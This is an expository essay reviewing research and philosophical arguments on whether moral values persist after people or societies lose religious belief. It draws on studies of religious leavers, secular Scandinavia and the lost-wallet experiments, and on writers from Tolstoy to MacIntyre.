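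*The values of religious nones, dones, and sacralized Americans* (Schwadel, Hardy and colleagues, 2021) used the same youth study to examine ten values from a widely used scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Five concern other people: tradition, conformity, security, benevolence and universalism. Participants who kept a religion endorsed all of these except universalism more than those who had left one or never had one. On tradition, conformity and security, which psychologists call conservation values, the leavers were closer to religious participants than the never religious were. The pattern was similar for benevolence, but the difference between leavers and the never religious was not statistically significant.

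The other five values concern the person who holds them. *'Residue effect'* (Gayman, 2021) reports that leavers were more likely than never-religious participants to value self-direction, pleasure and achievement. Schwadel and his colleagues suggest that people may particularly enjoy these after a religion has restricted them, though they call this speculation. Alternatively, young people who already valued independence and pleasure may have been the most likely to leave. The study recorded when participants left a religion, which is better than relying on memory. But these results don't show which explanation is right, because they compare leavers with other people instead of with their own earlier selves.

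Residue in conservation values was strongest among former evangelical Protestants. It was smaller and less consistent among people who had left Catholicism or mainline Protestantism, the older and generally more liberal denominations. Schwadel points out that evangelicals take part in church life more and hear more of its message. Bayle's view of education and custom would lead one to expect this pattern. But evangelical families may also pass on respect for tradition for reasons that have little to do with church. And if evangelicals start out with stronger conservation values than other Christians, they will have more left after giving up the same amount.

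A small group of participants joined a religion after having none. They valued security even more than people who had always been religious, and Gayman quotes Schwadel asking whether they learned this from their new religion or joined because they already valued security. Most had spent less time in a religion than the lifelong members, which makes the second explanation more plausible. If people's values affect whether they join a religion, they probably also affect whether they leave.

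*Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion* (2025) surveyed religious, formerly religious and never-religious people using the Morality as Cooperation questionnaire, which measures moral values that help people live together, including duty to family, heroism and deference to superiors. The researchers expected religious people to score highest and former believers' scores to fall over time, but found no significant differences among the three groups. This is weaker evidence against religious residue than it may seem, because if religious and never-religious people score the same, there is no religious difference for former believers to keep or lose. The result does show that differences among the groups depend on which values are measured. People can agree about family and bravery while disagreeing about purity, and former believers may keep most of their commitment to family and bravery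 because the people around them share it.

Religious rules about sex are a better test, because secular neighbours do not always share them, but the evidence is thin. The Daily Universe's *BYU research explores why people leave religion* describes a study that began in 2016 with 652 religious American 12-to-14-year-olds. Over the following nine years, those who left religion did worse on a set of measures that included risky sexual behaviour. The change was larger for those who left the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, a demanding church, than for those who left one of several other religions. Because the measures also included suicidal thoughts, the change may reflect distress more than changed morals. The study comes from Brigham Young University, which the church owns.

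### Political views

People who keep their respect for tradition and conformity might be expected to keep conservative politics too. *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025), by Van Tongeren and three colleagues, examined this in eight samples totaling 11,017 people. According to Petrova's *Study finds a shift toward liberal politics after leaving religion* (2025), the researchers considered whether leavers would remain fairly conservative, become as liberal as people who had never been religious, or react against their past and become even more liberal.

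Six of the samples were one-time surveys of adults in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, with 7,089 people in total. In five of the six, formerly religious people were significantly more liberal than religious people, and usually about as liberal as people who had never been religious. The formerly religious were the most liberal group only when the researchers pooled all six samples. In the two samples of young people that the researchers followed over time, people who left their religion were about as liberal as those who had never been religious.

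The last sample, of 1,857 adolescents and young adults, is the most informative because researchers measured both religion and politics repeatedly. Leaving a religion predicted a later move toward liberal views, but being liberal did not significantly predict leaving religion later.

Many sociologists have argued that politics changes first and religion follows. The Survey Center on American Life's *The Christian Right is Helping Drive Liberals Away From Religion* reports that Michael Hout and Claude Fischer proposed in 2002 that distaste for the Christian right had driven some left-leaning Americans out of religion. The new finding doesn't refute them. The young people came from a project called Family Foundations of Youth Development, and the roughly 1,300 participants that Cranney and his colleagues describe are all from Utah and Arizona, with 63% Latter-day Saints. A teenager leaving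 a tight-knit religious community in Utah may well change religion first and politics afterwards, while a liberal adult elsewhere may leave because of what the preacher says about elections.

Scandals over sexual abuse by clergy offer another way to study the effects of leaving, because they push people out of the Catholic Church for reasons unrelated to their politics. *Religion, Identity, and Preferences* uses surveys of millions of first-year American college students and county voting records to compare places where such scandals weakened Catholic identification with places where they did not. Weaker identification made people more progressive on social issues and gender norms, but more conservative on healthcare and military spending. The overall shift was to the left. Scandals might also change views directly, for instance by making people angry at male authority, so some of the effect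 on gender norms may not come from leaving. But such a direct effect does not easily explain why the same people became less favourable to public healthcare. They may have supported it partly because their church taught concern for the poor and sick.

People who leave a religion can keep some of its values while their politics change. They do endorse tradition and conformity less than religious people do, so some movement to the left is to be expected. The researchers also measured politics with one broad question, and someone can call herself liberal because of whom she now opposes. *Former Christians express more progressive political views than lifelong nonbelievers* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which former Christians in the United States were more liberal than nonreligious people raised without a religion. This difference seemed closely tied to how threatening they found conservative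 Christians. A person who grew up among such Christians may vehemently reject their politics and still be shocked by disrespect for parents.

### Losing belief and losing a congregation

The Spanish experiment gives a first indication that churchgoing does more for generosity than belief does. In the dictator game, Catholics who attended services at least once a month gave the stranger about €1.54 more than nonreligious players did, according to the researchers' statistical model. Catholics who attended less often gave only €0.48 more, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

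People who attend religious services might already be more generous than those who don't. *The impact of religious involvement on trust, volunteering, and perceived cooperativeness* (Aksoy and Wiertz, 2024) addresses this possibility using two British surveys that questioned the same people repeatedly, one with about 26,000 participants between 1991 and 2009 and the other with about 80,000 between 2009 and 2021. The method compares each person with themselves at other times, so that lasting differences between people, such as a generous temperament or a strict upbringing, cancel out. It also allows for the possibility that volunteering leads people to church. When people attended services more often, they tended to become more trusting and to volunteer more. An earlier version, *The impact of religious attendance on trust, volunteering, and cooperation* (2021), reports that belonging to a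 religion and considering it important had weaker effects than attendance.

The benefit of attendance was mostly confined to Anglicans and other Protestants. It was weaker and mostly not significant for Catholics and Hindus, and Muslims who attended more often were rated as less cooperative. If attendance worked mainly by strengthening belief in a God who rewards kindness, its effects should be more similar across religions that teach this belief. The pattern fits better with the explanation that churches recruit volunteers and connect members with local charities, which Britain's largest religious group can do most easily.

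Simple comparisons exaggerate the effect of religious attendance. *Scientists use cutting-edge analysis to determine whether church attendance really boosts charitable acts* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of 33,198 New Zealanders by Joseph Bulbulia, one of Van Tongeren's co-authors on the original residue paper, and four colleagues. They estimated that if every adult attended services at least four times a month, charitable donations would rise by about 2.4 billion New Zealand dollars, equal to about 4% of the government's budget. If nobody attended, volunteering would fall slightly but donations would not reliably fall. Bulbulia thinks this is probably because so few New Zealanders attend now, so the national estimate is a poor guide to how much an individual churchgoer's giving falls when she stops going.

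Attendance and belief usually decline together, and even these methods can't fully separate their effects. A person who stops believing tends to stop attending, and one who stops attending hears fewer sermons and may believe less. But the results consistently show that belonging or believing, without attending, has little effect on volunteering. So if people who leave volunteer less, losing the congregation is a more likely cause than losing the belief.

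People who attended religious services as children tend to be more generous as adults, but the evidence is ambiguous about whether this holds for those who later left their religion. *Childhood predictors of volunteering across 22 countries in the Global Flourishing Study* reports that adults who attended services at least weekly at age 12 were 1.61 times as likely to volunteer as those who never did. *Childhood predictors of charitable giving and helping across 22 countries* reports a ratio for giving to charity of 2.20 in Japan but only 1.16 in Spain. Many adults who attended at 12 still attend, so current attendance could account for much of the association. The low Spanish ratio is consistent with the finding that former Catholics in Granada showed no residue of their former religion.

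Belief may matter more for opinions than for volunteering. Gayman (2026), in *New research shows God-believing ‘nones’ align closely with religious Americans*, reports Schwadel's finding that unaffiliated Americans who believe in God are far more likely than other unaffiliated people to share the policy preferences of the religious. Nautilus' *Does belief in God not political party drive conservatism* adds that this held when he controlled for political party. Because these believers have no religious affiliation, current membership cannot explain why they agree with the religious. Schwadel's survey does not show whether belief in God shaped their opinions or people with conservative opinions find it easier to keep believing in God.

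### How quickly commitments change

Religious belief and practice usually start to weaken before people leave. *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion* (Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues, 2024) used a survey that followed about 20,000 Dutch adults over 11 waves. Among the 450 who left Christianity during that time, belief and practice declined before, during and after they left. *Declines in Religiousness Dimensions across Adolescence as Predictors of Religious Deidentification* (Hardy, Hendricks and colleagues, 2023) found that religiousness fell significantly during adolescence among 1,144 participants in an American youth study, all of whom still identified with a religion at the time.

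Chen and Streib (2026), in *Characteristics, Predictors and Outcomes of Religious Deconversion*, analysed 4,451 people in Germany and the United States, 502 of whom they could follow over time, with measurements about eight years before and eight years after leaving. People who would later leave were already less convinced that their religion's texts and teachings were true. They were also more open to new experience, less outgoing, and had poorer relationships with others. Afterwards, leavers stood out for enjoying demanding thought and were still less outgoing.

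People may stop believing in a religion before they stop identifying with it, which complicates comparisons of them before and after they leave. Someone who stops calling himself Catholic at 25 may have stopped believing at 20. If he came to care less about obedience in between, a researcher who first questions him at 24 will correctly conclude that he was different before he left, but his loss of belief may still have caused the difference. The openness that Chen and Streib found eight years earlier is harder to explain this way. At least some of the independence that leavers show probably helped them leave.

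Personality changes little around the time people leave their religion. The Dutch leavers became slightly less agreeable, conscientious and open to experience, but no less happy. Cranney and his colleagues report that 886 leavers in the New Zealand panel became less agreeable before they left, but also scored higher on honesty and humility, a trait that includes modesty and a lack of greed. Locke feared something like the drop in conscientiousness, but the rise in honesty is the opposite of what he feared. Neither study found anything like a moral collapse, though both measured traits with questionnaires.

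Prayer and churchgoing often decline years before a person leaves their religion. Political views can change within a few years of leaving. Most volunteers still volunteer a year after they leave, and respect for authority and tradition lasts even longer. Many people who left in their teens or early twenties still have some of it in their mid-to-late twenties. This order makes sense if commitments last longer when something besides the belief supports them. Little besides belief in God supports prayer, but parents, schools and employers continue to reward obedience.

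However, the residue in moral foundations appears to fade. In the youth study, participants who had been out of religion longer were closer to those who had never been religious, and *Religious Identity and Morality* cautiously concludes that the residue "may erode over time". All the participants were about the same age, so those who left longest ago were also those who left youngest. A woman who left at 14 has had eleven years to change by age 25, but she also received less religious teaching than a friend who left at 22. Either could explain her weaker attachment to authority. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to measure the same leavers' values several times after they left and see whether each person's scores keep falling.

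Other results on decay are mixed. Political views showed no gradual fading, since leavers were more liberal regardless of how long ago they had left. The formerly religious participants in *Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion* did not show the expected decline in cooperative values either, though there was no gap for them to close. Chen and Streib wrote in the submitted version of their paper that signs of residue seemed to be "overturned" as leavers came to find religion irrelevant, but the published abstract omits this, and their measures mostly concerned religiousness and personality rather than morals. The evidence for slow decay within a person's lifetime therefore comes mainly from the binding values of young Americans. Whether their children will inherit what remains is a separate question.

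## Countries where most people are not religious

Americans who leave a church still live among people who mostly believe in God, and those believers' expectations may help keep them honest. Unbelievers in Denmark and Sweden have much less of this support, because most of their neighbours don't believe either. If a society needs a religious majority to keep order, Denmark and Sweden should have more crime than religious countries.

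### Denmark and Sweden

Phil Zuckerman, a sociologist at Pitzer College, interviewed Danes and Swedes about religion for his book *Society without God*. In *The Secular Soul of the North*, he describes a Danish couple, Arne and Agnethe, who go to church regularly but believe in neither God nor life after death. They laughed heartily when he asked about the virgin birth and the resurrection. He considers them fairly typical Danes apart from the churchgoing, which is rare in Scandinavia.

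According to the magazine PopMatters, most of the people Zuckerman interviewed saw being Christian as a matter of keeping certain traditions and values. They were typically baptized, confirmed and married in church, and they felt that Christianity had given their society important values to live by, but they had largely given up its supernatural claims. Zuckerman calls this "cultural religion". Their example is evidence that people can keep moral values without believing in God, but not that they would have had the same values without a Christian past.

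Christianity Today (2010) points out that Zuckerman interviewed only 149 people (103 Danes, 39 Swedes and 7 immigrants from outside Scandinavia) and did not choose them at random. He acknowledges that he cannot generalise from them to all Danes and Swedes. Interviews also show only what people say they value, so his claims about conduct rest on crime statistics. The Immanent Frame's *The virtues of godlessness* quotes him as writing that murder, aggravated assault and rape are rarer in Denmark and Sweden than almost anywhere else, but that petty crime and burglary may be relatively common and have risen in recent decades. Burglary is arguably a better test than murder of Locke's fear that people without God will cheat when they can, since it tempts more people. But burglary figures can also be higher in rich countries because there is more to steal, and where victims trust the police enough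 to report thefts.

Zuckerman (2015), in *Think religion makes society less violent?*, compares countries worldwide using a 2011 United Nations study of homicide. The ten countries with the highest homicide rates were all very religious. Those with the lowest were nearly all very secular, and seven of them, including Sweden, were among the least theistic countries in the world. He finds a similar pattern within the United States, where the ten states with the most believers generally do worse on homicide and other social problems than the ten with the fewest. For example, the rate of deaths from child abuse was twice as high in Mississippi, which is highly religious, as in New Hampshire.

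Not all secular countries resemble Denmark. Zuckerman's list of the most secular societies also includes Czechia and Estonia, which were under communist rule for decades, and China and Vietnam, whose human rights records he calls poor. In *Society without God*, he claims only that most of the least religious democracies are prosperous and successful. Counting only democracies excludes China and Vietnam, but it also selects countries that already have fairly good institutions, which may keep crime low.

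### Lost wallets

In the experiments on distrust of atheists, the fictional Richard takes the money from a wallet he finds. *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) tested what real people do with a stranger's wallet. Research assistants went into banks, hotels, post offices, museums, police stations and similar places in 355 cities across 40 countries. They handed a wallet to an employee at the counter, said they had found it around the corner, asked the employee to take care of it and hurried off without leaving a name.

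The assistants handed in 17,303 wallets. The standard wallet was a transparent card case containing a key, a shopping list in the local language and three business cards with the supposed owner's name and email address. Some wallets also held the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers counted a wallet as reported if someone emailed the owner within 100 days.

Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tried a larger sum, $94.15. The reporting rate in these countries rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the small sum and 72% with the large one. When the researchers asked 299 members of the public to predict the American results, the respondents guessed on average that the rate would fall from 73% with no money to 55% with $94.15.

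Fear of getting caught does not seem to explain why money made people more honest, since security cameras and bystanders made no meaningful difference to the effect. Cohn and his colleagues propose two other motives, concern for the owner and reluctance to see oneself as a thief. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet if it contained a key, which is valuable only to the owner. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. Neither motive depends on believing in God, though believers may have learned both in church.

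Average reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76% across countries, and much of this variation remained after the researchers controlled for national wealth. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, Switzerland and Norway had the highest rates and China and Morocco the lowest. Zuckerman lists Norway and China among the most secular countries and Morocco among the most religious, so neither religious nor secular countries always have high rates. Cohn and colleagues found that rates tended to be higher in countries with inclusive political institutions, better education and moral norms that extend beyond one's own group.

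The national ranking is weaker evidence than the effect of money, because the researchers could randomly assign money to wallets but not religion to countries. They also counted employees as not reporting a wallet if they locked it in a drawer and waited for the owner to return, which may be normal practice in some places. All the recipients were at work, often in large institutions with rules about lost property. The results don't show whether those who reported a wallet believed in God.

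### Security as a common cause

Secular countries tend to be richer, healthier and better governed than religious ones. If good government reduces both crime and religion, secular countries can have less crime even if losing religion does some harm. In a hypothetical set of 20 countries, ten are well governed and ten are badly governed. Eight of the well-governed countries are secular, with 2 murders a year per 100,000 people, and two are religious, with 1. Eight of the badly governed countries are religious, with 10 murders per 100,000 people, and two are secular, with 12. In both groups, the religious countries have a lower murder rate than the secular ones. Yet across all 20 countries, the average rate is 8.2 in the religious countries and only 4 in the secular ones, because most of the religious countries are badly governed.

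Zuckerman says his figures cannot establish that secularism makes societies better. They do count against the prediction he mainly set out to challenge, that a society without faith must collapse. But they can't rule out that secularism does some smaller harm that good government conceals.

Income inequality is one possible cause of both higher homicide rates and greater religiosity. Replicability-Index, a blog on the reliability of psychological research, cites eight studies in which more unequal societies had higher homicide rates. *Rising Security and Religious Decline* (Molteni, 2024) cites several studies in which people in more unequal countries were more religious.

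Molteni reviews the evidence for insecurity theory, which the political scientists Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart formalised. They argue that people who feel vulnerable to poverty, illness or violence turn to religion, which offers comfort, a sense that suffering has meaning, and a congregation that may help with money. As a country becomes safer and richer, people need this support less, and religion declines.

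Comparisons between countries support the theory well. People are more religious in countries with shorter life expectancy, less welfare spending, higher unemployment or experience of war. Studies that follow the same countries over time have much less consistent results. In one, attendance at services fell as welfare spending rose, while in another, changes in welfare spending had no effect on average. A third found that rising income and life expectancy predicted falling attendance, but that the expansion of university education predicted it better than either.

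Sudden disasters have clearer effects. After an earthquake in New Zealand, religious faith rose in the worst-affected region and declined elsewhere. But such revivals are usually small and brief, and may consist mostly of religious people becoming more devout. Personal misfortune has even less effect. The most consistent effect comes from the death of a partner, which one study associated with a rise of only 4 percentage points in the chance of attending services monthly.

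Molteni suggests that security mainly affects how parents raise their children. People form most of their religious beliefs when young and change little afterwards. Once a country is secure enough, many parents stop thinking it important to pass on a religion, and the decline continues by itself. Moving from Rwanda's level of security to Sweden's would matter, but the difference between France and Belgium would not. This threshold would explain why security predicts religiosity much better across very different countries than across similar ones. Molteni concedes that it doesn't explain why most Muslim-majority countries have modernised to some extent without becoming secular.

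The objection to Zuckerman's figures does not depend on insecurity theory. Education, for instance, could reduce both religion and crime even if security had no effect on religion. Religion may also affect social conditions, since it can shape economies and welfare states. If Protestant churches helped create the Danish welfare state, Denmark's present order is partly a legacy of the religion that Danes have given up.

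### Gods, courts and police

Ara Norenzayan, one of the psychologists behind the experiment with Richard, argues that religion once did work that governments now do. Everybody in a small community knows who cheats, but people in a large society constantly deal with strangers they will never meet again. Norenzayan thinks that belief in "Big Gods", powerful gods who watch everyone and punish wrongdoing, gave strangers a reason to cooperate and so helped societies grow. Courts and police later gave them other reasons, and welfare states took over much of the care of the poor and sick. On this account, Danes can do without belief in God because they have reliable institutions, but losing religion might do more damage in a country with corrupt courts.

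If Norenzayan is right, religious people should be more cooperative than nonreligious people mainly where institutions are weak. Valencia Caicedo, Dohmen and Pondorfer (2023) tested this in *Religion and Cooperation across the Globe* with representative surveys from 75 countries, using questions that economists had validated against people's choices in experiments. They combined answers about trust, altruism and returning favours into one prosocial index. They also measured negative reciprocity, the willingness to take revenge or punish unfair treatment.

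They compared members of five world religions with nonreligious people in the same country, controlling for age, sex, education, income and self-rated ability in maths. The gaps, in standard deviations, were as follows:

| Countries | Prosocial index | Negative reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker institutions | 0.25 higher | 0.18 lower |
| Stronger institutions | 0.13 higher | 0.08 lower |
| Smaller population | 0.09 higher | 0.11 lower |
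| Larger population | 0.20 higher | 0.08 lower |

Religious people scored higher on the prosocial index everywhere, but their lead was about half as large where institutions were strong. If scores follow a bell curve, about 60% of religious people in badly governed countries score above the average nonreligious person, compared with 55% in well-governed ones. The difference between the leads is statistically significant, but not by a wide margin. Religious people's lead was also larger in more populous countries, as Norenzayan would expect. But population is a crude measure of how often people deal with strangers. Denmark has a small population, yet people in Copenhagen pass many strangers every day.

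Negative reciprocity fits his argument less well. Valencia Caicedo and his colleagues interpret religious people's lower scores as a sign that they leave punishment to God. Where institutions such as courts and police are strong, nonreligious people should be able to leave punishment to the state, so the gap should shrink. It was smaller there, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers take no position on cause and effect, and religious people's lead might be smaller in well-governed countries for other reasons. The researchers counted anyone who said they belonged to a religion as religious. Arne and Agnethe might well say this in a survey, and if many people in well-governed countries are like them, the religious group there contains many unbelievers. That would narrow the gap even if belief had the same effect everywhere. The index also relies on people's descriptions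 of themselves, which tend to make religious people look better than they are.

What people believe about God may matter as well as whether they believe. Valencia Caicedo and his colleagues cite a 2012 study by Azim Shariff and Mijke Rhemtulla, who found less crime in countries where more people believed in hell, but more crime where more people believed in heaven. This fits the idea that fear of punishment restrains people, but it is another comparison between countries, and something else could influence both belief and crime. If the idea is right, people who stop fearing hell may lose that restraint while still believing in God.

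### A retracted study of homicide

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by following the same countries over time, as the British surveys of churchgoing followed the same people. Cory Clark and four colleagues, including Shariff, did this for up to 176 countries between 1945 and 2010, and published their results in *Psychological Science* in January 2020. On average, changes in the share of people with a religion were not significantly related to changes in homicide. But they also reported that homicide rose as religion declined in countries with low average IQ scores, and suggested that religion was more useful for controlling violence there.

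The authors asked to retract the paper that June after readers raised concerns about it, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Retraction of Clark et al. (2020) and Editorial by Editor-in-Chief Patricia Bauer*. Bauer's *Retraction of “Declines in Religiosity Predict Increases in Violent Crime”* gives their reasons. Their IQ data came largely from a compilation by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, which used unrepresentative samples. Many countries had provided no homicide figures, so the data set contained estimates based on other variables, some of which were related to what the researchers were studying. When Clark and her colleagues removed these estimates, the effects disappeared.

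Estimates can create a finding. Suppose someone fills in missing homicide rates by assuming that poorer countries have more murders. If a researcher uses these figures and finds more murders in poor countries, that result comes partly from the assumption.

Retraction Watch's *Editors in chief past and present apologize for publishing article* (2020) reports that one of the paper's four reviewers had recommended rejection because of doubts about using homicide to measure violence. The other three recommended acceptance, and the editors sided with them. The lack of a relationship on average came from the same unreliable homicide data, so the failure of the analysis does not show that religious decline is harmless.

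Errors in handling differences between countries have also made religion look worse than it is. Retraction Watch's *Authors retract paper claiming religious upbringing is linked to less generosity* (2019) describes a *Current Biology* paper by the psychologist Jean Decety and his colleagues, who withdrew it in August 2019. Shariff and others had published a re-analysis in 2016, after finding that the original analysis handled differences between countries incorrectly.

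We could learn little from even perfect national statistics about how losing a belief affects a person's behavior. Suppose a country of 10 million people has 100 murders a year, and 50,000 of its people lose their faith. If they are as likely to kill as everyone else, they will commit about one murder every two years. If losing their faith doubled that rate, the national total would rise from 100 murders a year to 100.5, which is too small a change to notice.

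Most people in a secular country may never have lost a religious belief. Molteni explains that religion declines mainly because less religious generations replace more religious ones, rather than because adults change their minds. A low murder rate among Danes who grew up without belief in God is evidence that people can learn to behave well without it. It is much weaker evidence about how a devout 40-year-old would behave after concluding that God does not exist, because she learned her morals together with her religion.

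### When people go to church less

Economists have looked for events that change people's religious lives for reasons unrelated to their morals. One was the repeal of American "blue laws", which restricted work and trade on Sundays. Nearly every state had such laws by the end of the 19th century, according to MIT News' *The cost of repealing blue laws*, and a push to repeal them began in the 1960s. Once shops could open on Sundays, churches had to compete with them.

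Gruber and Hungerman (2008), in *The Church vs. the Mall*, found that church attendance and donations fell after states repealed laws restricting Sunday trading. Religious observance had not been declining before the repeals, and nonreligious organisations did not suffer comparable losses. Few people gave up church completely. In Christianity Today's *Church Life* (2006), Hungerman explains that weekly churchgoers might start going once a month, and monthly ones only at Christmas and Easter. Donations to other charities rose as donations to churches fell, so people may have redirected their giving more than they reduced it.

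Drinking and drug use increased after repeal, but only among people who had been religious. Before repeal, people who didn't go to church were about 10% more likely to drink heavily than churchgoers, and afterwards they were only about 5% more likely. If the cause had been that Sunday shopping made alcohol easier to buy, nonreligious people should have drunk more too. The result suggests that regular churchgoing helps people keep rules about drink and drugs, which have less support outside church than rules against theft or violence.

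David Laband, an economist who wrote a book on blue laws, told Liberty magazine that he was sceptical of the findings on alcohol and drugs, especially because drugs remained illegal. But people may use illegal drugs more when they see less of their congregation, so his objection is not decisive. The size of the effect is a better reason for caution. Gerber, Gruber and Hungerman, in *Does Church Attendance Cause People to Vote?*, estimated that repeal reduced church attendance by 5%. It would be surprising if such a small drop halved the difference in heavy drinking, unless it was concentrated among the people most tempted to drink. They also found that voter turnout fell by about one percentage point, a smaller change that is easier to believe.

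The sexual abuse scandals in the Catholic Church, which moved some Americans' politics to the left, also affected how much people gave to charity. Because scandals became public at different times in different places, Bottan and Perez-Truglia (2015), in *Losing my religion*, could compare changes in an area after a scandal with changes over the same period in areas without one. According to the National Catholic Reporter, they identified more than 3,000 scandals between 1980 and 2010 and found that people in the affected areas left the church and charitable giving there fell substantially. UCLA Anderson Review reports their estimate that the scandals could cost $2.36 billion a year in donations. By comparison, the church had paid about $3 billion in settlements and judgments over several decades.

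Religion Dispatches' *How to Make Nones and Lose Money* notes that the scandals reduced participation and giving but not necessarily faith. The researchers suggest that people who stop attending church feel less social pressure to give. This agrees with the British surveys in which attendance mattered more than belief for volunteering. But Catholics who still attended might also have given less, because they were angry at the church or no longer trusted it with their money.

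Some Catholics took their donations to other churches. Hungerman estimated in *Substitution and Stigma* that the scandals brought more than $3 billion to non-Catholic faiths. Baptist churches gained significantly, while the Episcopal Church, whose services are much closer to Catholic ones, did not. These donors changed churches but stayed religious, so not all the money that Catholic parishes lost can be attributed to unbelief.

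## The claim that secular morality withers over generations

The studies of churchgoing and of people who leave their religion follow participants for two decades at most. Writers who compare secular morality to cut flowers can accept all these findings, because they expect most of the damage to appear later, among the children and grandchildren of people who stopped believing.

### From Tolstoy to the present

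When the German Ethical Society asked the novelist Leo Tolstoy whether morality could exist independently of religion, he answered no. His *Religion and Morality*, first printed in 1894, compares secular moralists to children who want to move a plant they like, tear off the root because they don't like it, and stick the rest in the ground. Another comparison, closer to slow decay, is to an orchestra whose conductor is replaced by a man who knows nothing about music. The orchestra plays on for a while from momentum and the players' previous knowledge, but it ends in confusion. Tolstoy thought this confusion was already beginning.

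By religion he meant a person's view of their place in the universe: that they live for their own happiness, for the good of a group such as a family or nation, or to do the will of God. He did not mean that people needed churches, most of which he thought had perverted Christianity. He held that everyone, including atheists, has one of these three views. On this definition nobody can be moral without religion, because nobody is without religion, and no study of atheists could show otherwise. Beyond the definition, he claimed that only people who live to do the will of God have a reason to sacrifice themselves for strangers.

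The American Quaker philosopher Elton Trueblood gave the metaphor its usual form in *The Predicament of Modern Man* (1944). He called the West a "cut-flower civilization" because it was trying to keep the dignity of the individual without the belief that God made every person in his image. Such flowers can look fresh for a while, he wrote, but "they will eventually die". Trueblood thought atheists were naive rather than wicked, because they expected their way of life to survive a contest with fanatics. His main example was Germany, where many people had held humane beliefs without enthusiasm and had lost to people who believed enthusiastically in a master race.

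Will Herberg, a former communist who became a Jewish theologian, repeated the image in *Judaism and Modern Man* (1951) and credited it to "one writer", meaning Trueblood. The popular version of the passage, as in Sound Theology's *Will Herberg*, omits the credit, which may be why people often attribute the image to Herberg.

Writers still use the image. In 2024 the biologist Richard Dawkins called himself a "cultural Christian" who loves hymns and feels at home in the Christian ethos but does not believe, much like the Danes whom Zuckerman interviewed. The American commentator Ben Shapiro (2024) replied in *The Cut Flowers Civilization* by quoting Herberg, and argued that nobody can build a civilization on religious foundations while making the case for dissolving them. The National Catholic Register's more recent commentary, *The Cut Flowers of a Fatherless West*, describes the flowers as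 already withering.

### Why values might need their roots

Values might not depend on beliefs in the way that flowers depend on roots, so the comparison with flowers needs a supporting argument. Friedrich Nietzsche, who had no wish to save Christianity, offered one. According to LitCharts' summary of *Twilight of the Idols*, he used a passage on the novelist George Eliot to attack what he saw as an English habit of abandoning the Christian God while keeping Christian morality. Nietzsche regarded Christianity as a system whose parts stand or fall together. Its morality, he argued, consists of God's commands, so people who stop believing in God lose the right to it. If the English felt that they knew good and evil by intuition, he thought, this only showed how thoroughly Christianity had trained them. Tolstoy considered Nietzsche irrefutable on this point but drew the opposite conclusion,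 that people should return to God.

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, made a similar argument about the word "ought". In the ordinary sense, a machine ought to be oiled because it runs badly without oil. Christianity took from the Torah the idea that God lays down moral law, and "ought" came to mean that a law binds us, as if a judge could find us guilty. People later gave up the idea of divine law but kept using the word with the same solemn emphasis. Anscombe compared this to a society that still calls people "criminal" after abolishing and forgetting criminal law and courts, so that the word keeps its emotional effect but has lost its meaning.

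Anscombe recommended dropping the moral "ought" and using words such as "unjust" instead, since Aristotle had done ethics without any notion of moral obligation. She did not predict that morality would decay. On her view, an atheist who refuses to cheat the grocer because cheating is unjust makes perfect sense. She also thought that Protestants at the Reformation had largely given up the idea of divine law as something to obey. If so, "ought" had kept its psychological force for about four centuries after many of its users lost the belief behind it, longer than we would expect if secular morality withered over generations.

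Alasdair MacIntyre extended the diagnosis to all moral language in *After Virtue* (1981). He imagined a catastrophe that destroys science. Later generations memorise surviving parts of the periodic table and recite Euclid's theorems like incantations, as First Things' *The Achievement of Alasdair MacIntyre* recounts, and hardly anyone realises that this is not science. MacIntyre believed that something similar had happened to morality. *Moral Esperanto* describes how he compared the modern sense of moral obligation to the Polynesian idea of taboo, which puzzled Captain Cook's sailors. According to Chow's *Review of After Virtue (3rd edition) by Alasdair MacIntyre*, his evidence included debates about war, abortion and justice in which the two sides start from premises so different that neither can persuade the other.

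MacIntyre's *After Virtue*, which Malik (2014) calls brilliant but frustrating in *the unravelling of morality*, offers less support than they might hope to writers who compare secular morality to a cut flower. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* explains that his remedy was Aristotle's ethics, practised in small communities, so for him what morality lacks is a shared way of reasoning about how to live. Belief in God alone would not supply this, since Christians also disagree with one another about war. People can also agree not to steal even if they will never agree about abortion.

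Combining these writers gives an argument with five steps:

1. Western belief in the equal worth of every person came from Judaism and Christianity (historical).
2. This belief makes sense, or is justified, only if there is a God who made people or gives them commands (conceptual).
3. Many people who have stopped believing in God still hold it, from habit and upbringing (historical).
4. When people cannot justify a value, it becomes weaker each time they pass it on, and gives way to rival creeds that others hold with conviction (a psychological generalisation).
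5. So in societies that stay secular, belief in equal worth, and the conduct that depends on it, will decline over generations (a prediction).

Nietzsche and Anscombe mainly support the conceptual step. Even if they are right, morality need not decline, because people can hold a value for centuries without being able to justify it. The prediction therefore depends on the psychological generalisation, for which Trueblood gives a brief reason: "Those who make can also set aside." He means that people who suspect they invented their standards will feel free to drop them when keeping them becomes hard. If Haidt is right that moral judgments come mostly from intuition, with reasons added afterwards, losing the reason should matter much less than Trueblood thought.

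### Replies to the argument

One reply is that a value's origin does not determine what supports it now. Astrologers contributed a good deal to astronomy, but astronomers don't need to believe in horoscopes. Trueblood credits Christianity with turning the ancient world against infanticide. Even if he is right, a parent today can oppose infanticide because it kills a child. Nietzsche would ask why an unbeliever should care about every child and not only her own, so the reply works only if she has a reason to care that doesn't depend on religious belief.

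Someone raised without religion may still have moral reasons older than any creed. The four-year-olds in Turiel's experiments objected to hitting even when the teacher allowed it. The biologist T. H. Huxley argued in a lecture on evolution and ethics that animals and people who live in groups learn to suppress impulses that would harm the group. Tolstoy answered that a band of brigands needs the same restraint among its members. Living in groups may explain why people treat their companions decently, but not why they should care about strangers. Huxley's argument therefore accounts well for rules against theft and violence within a society, but poorly for the belief that everyone has equal worth.

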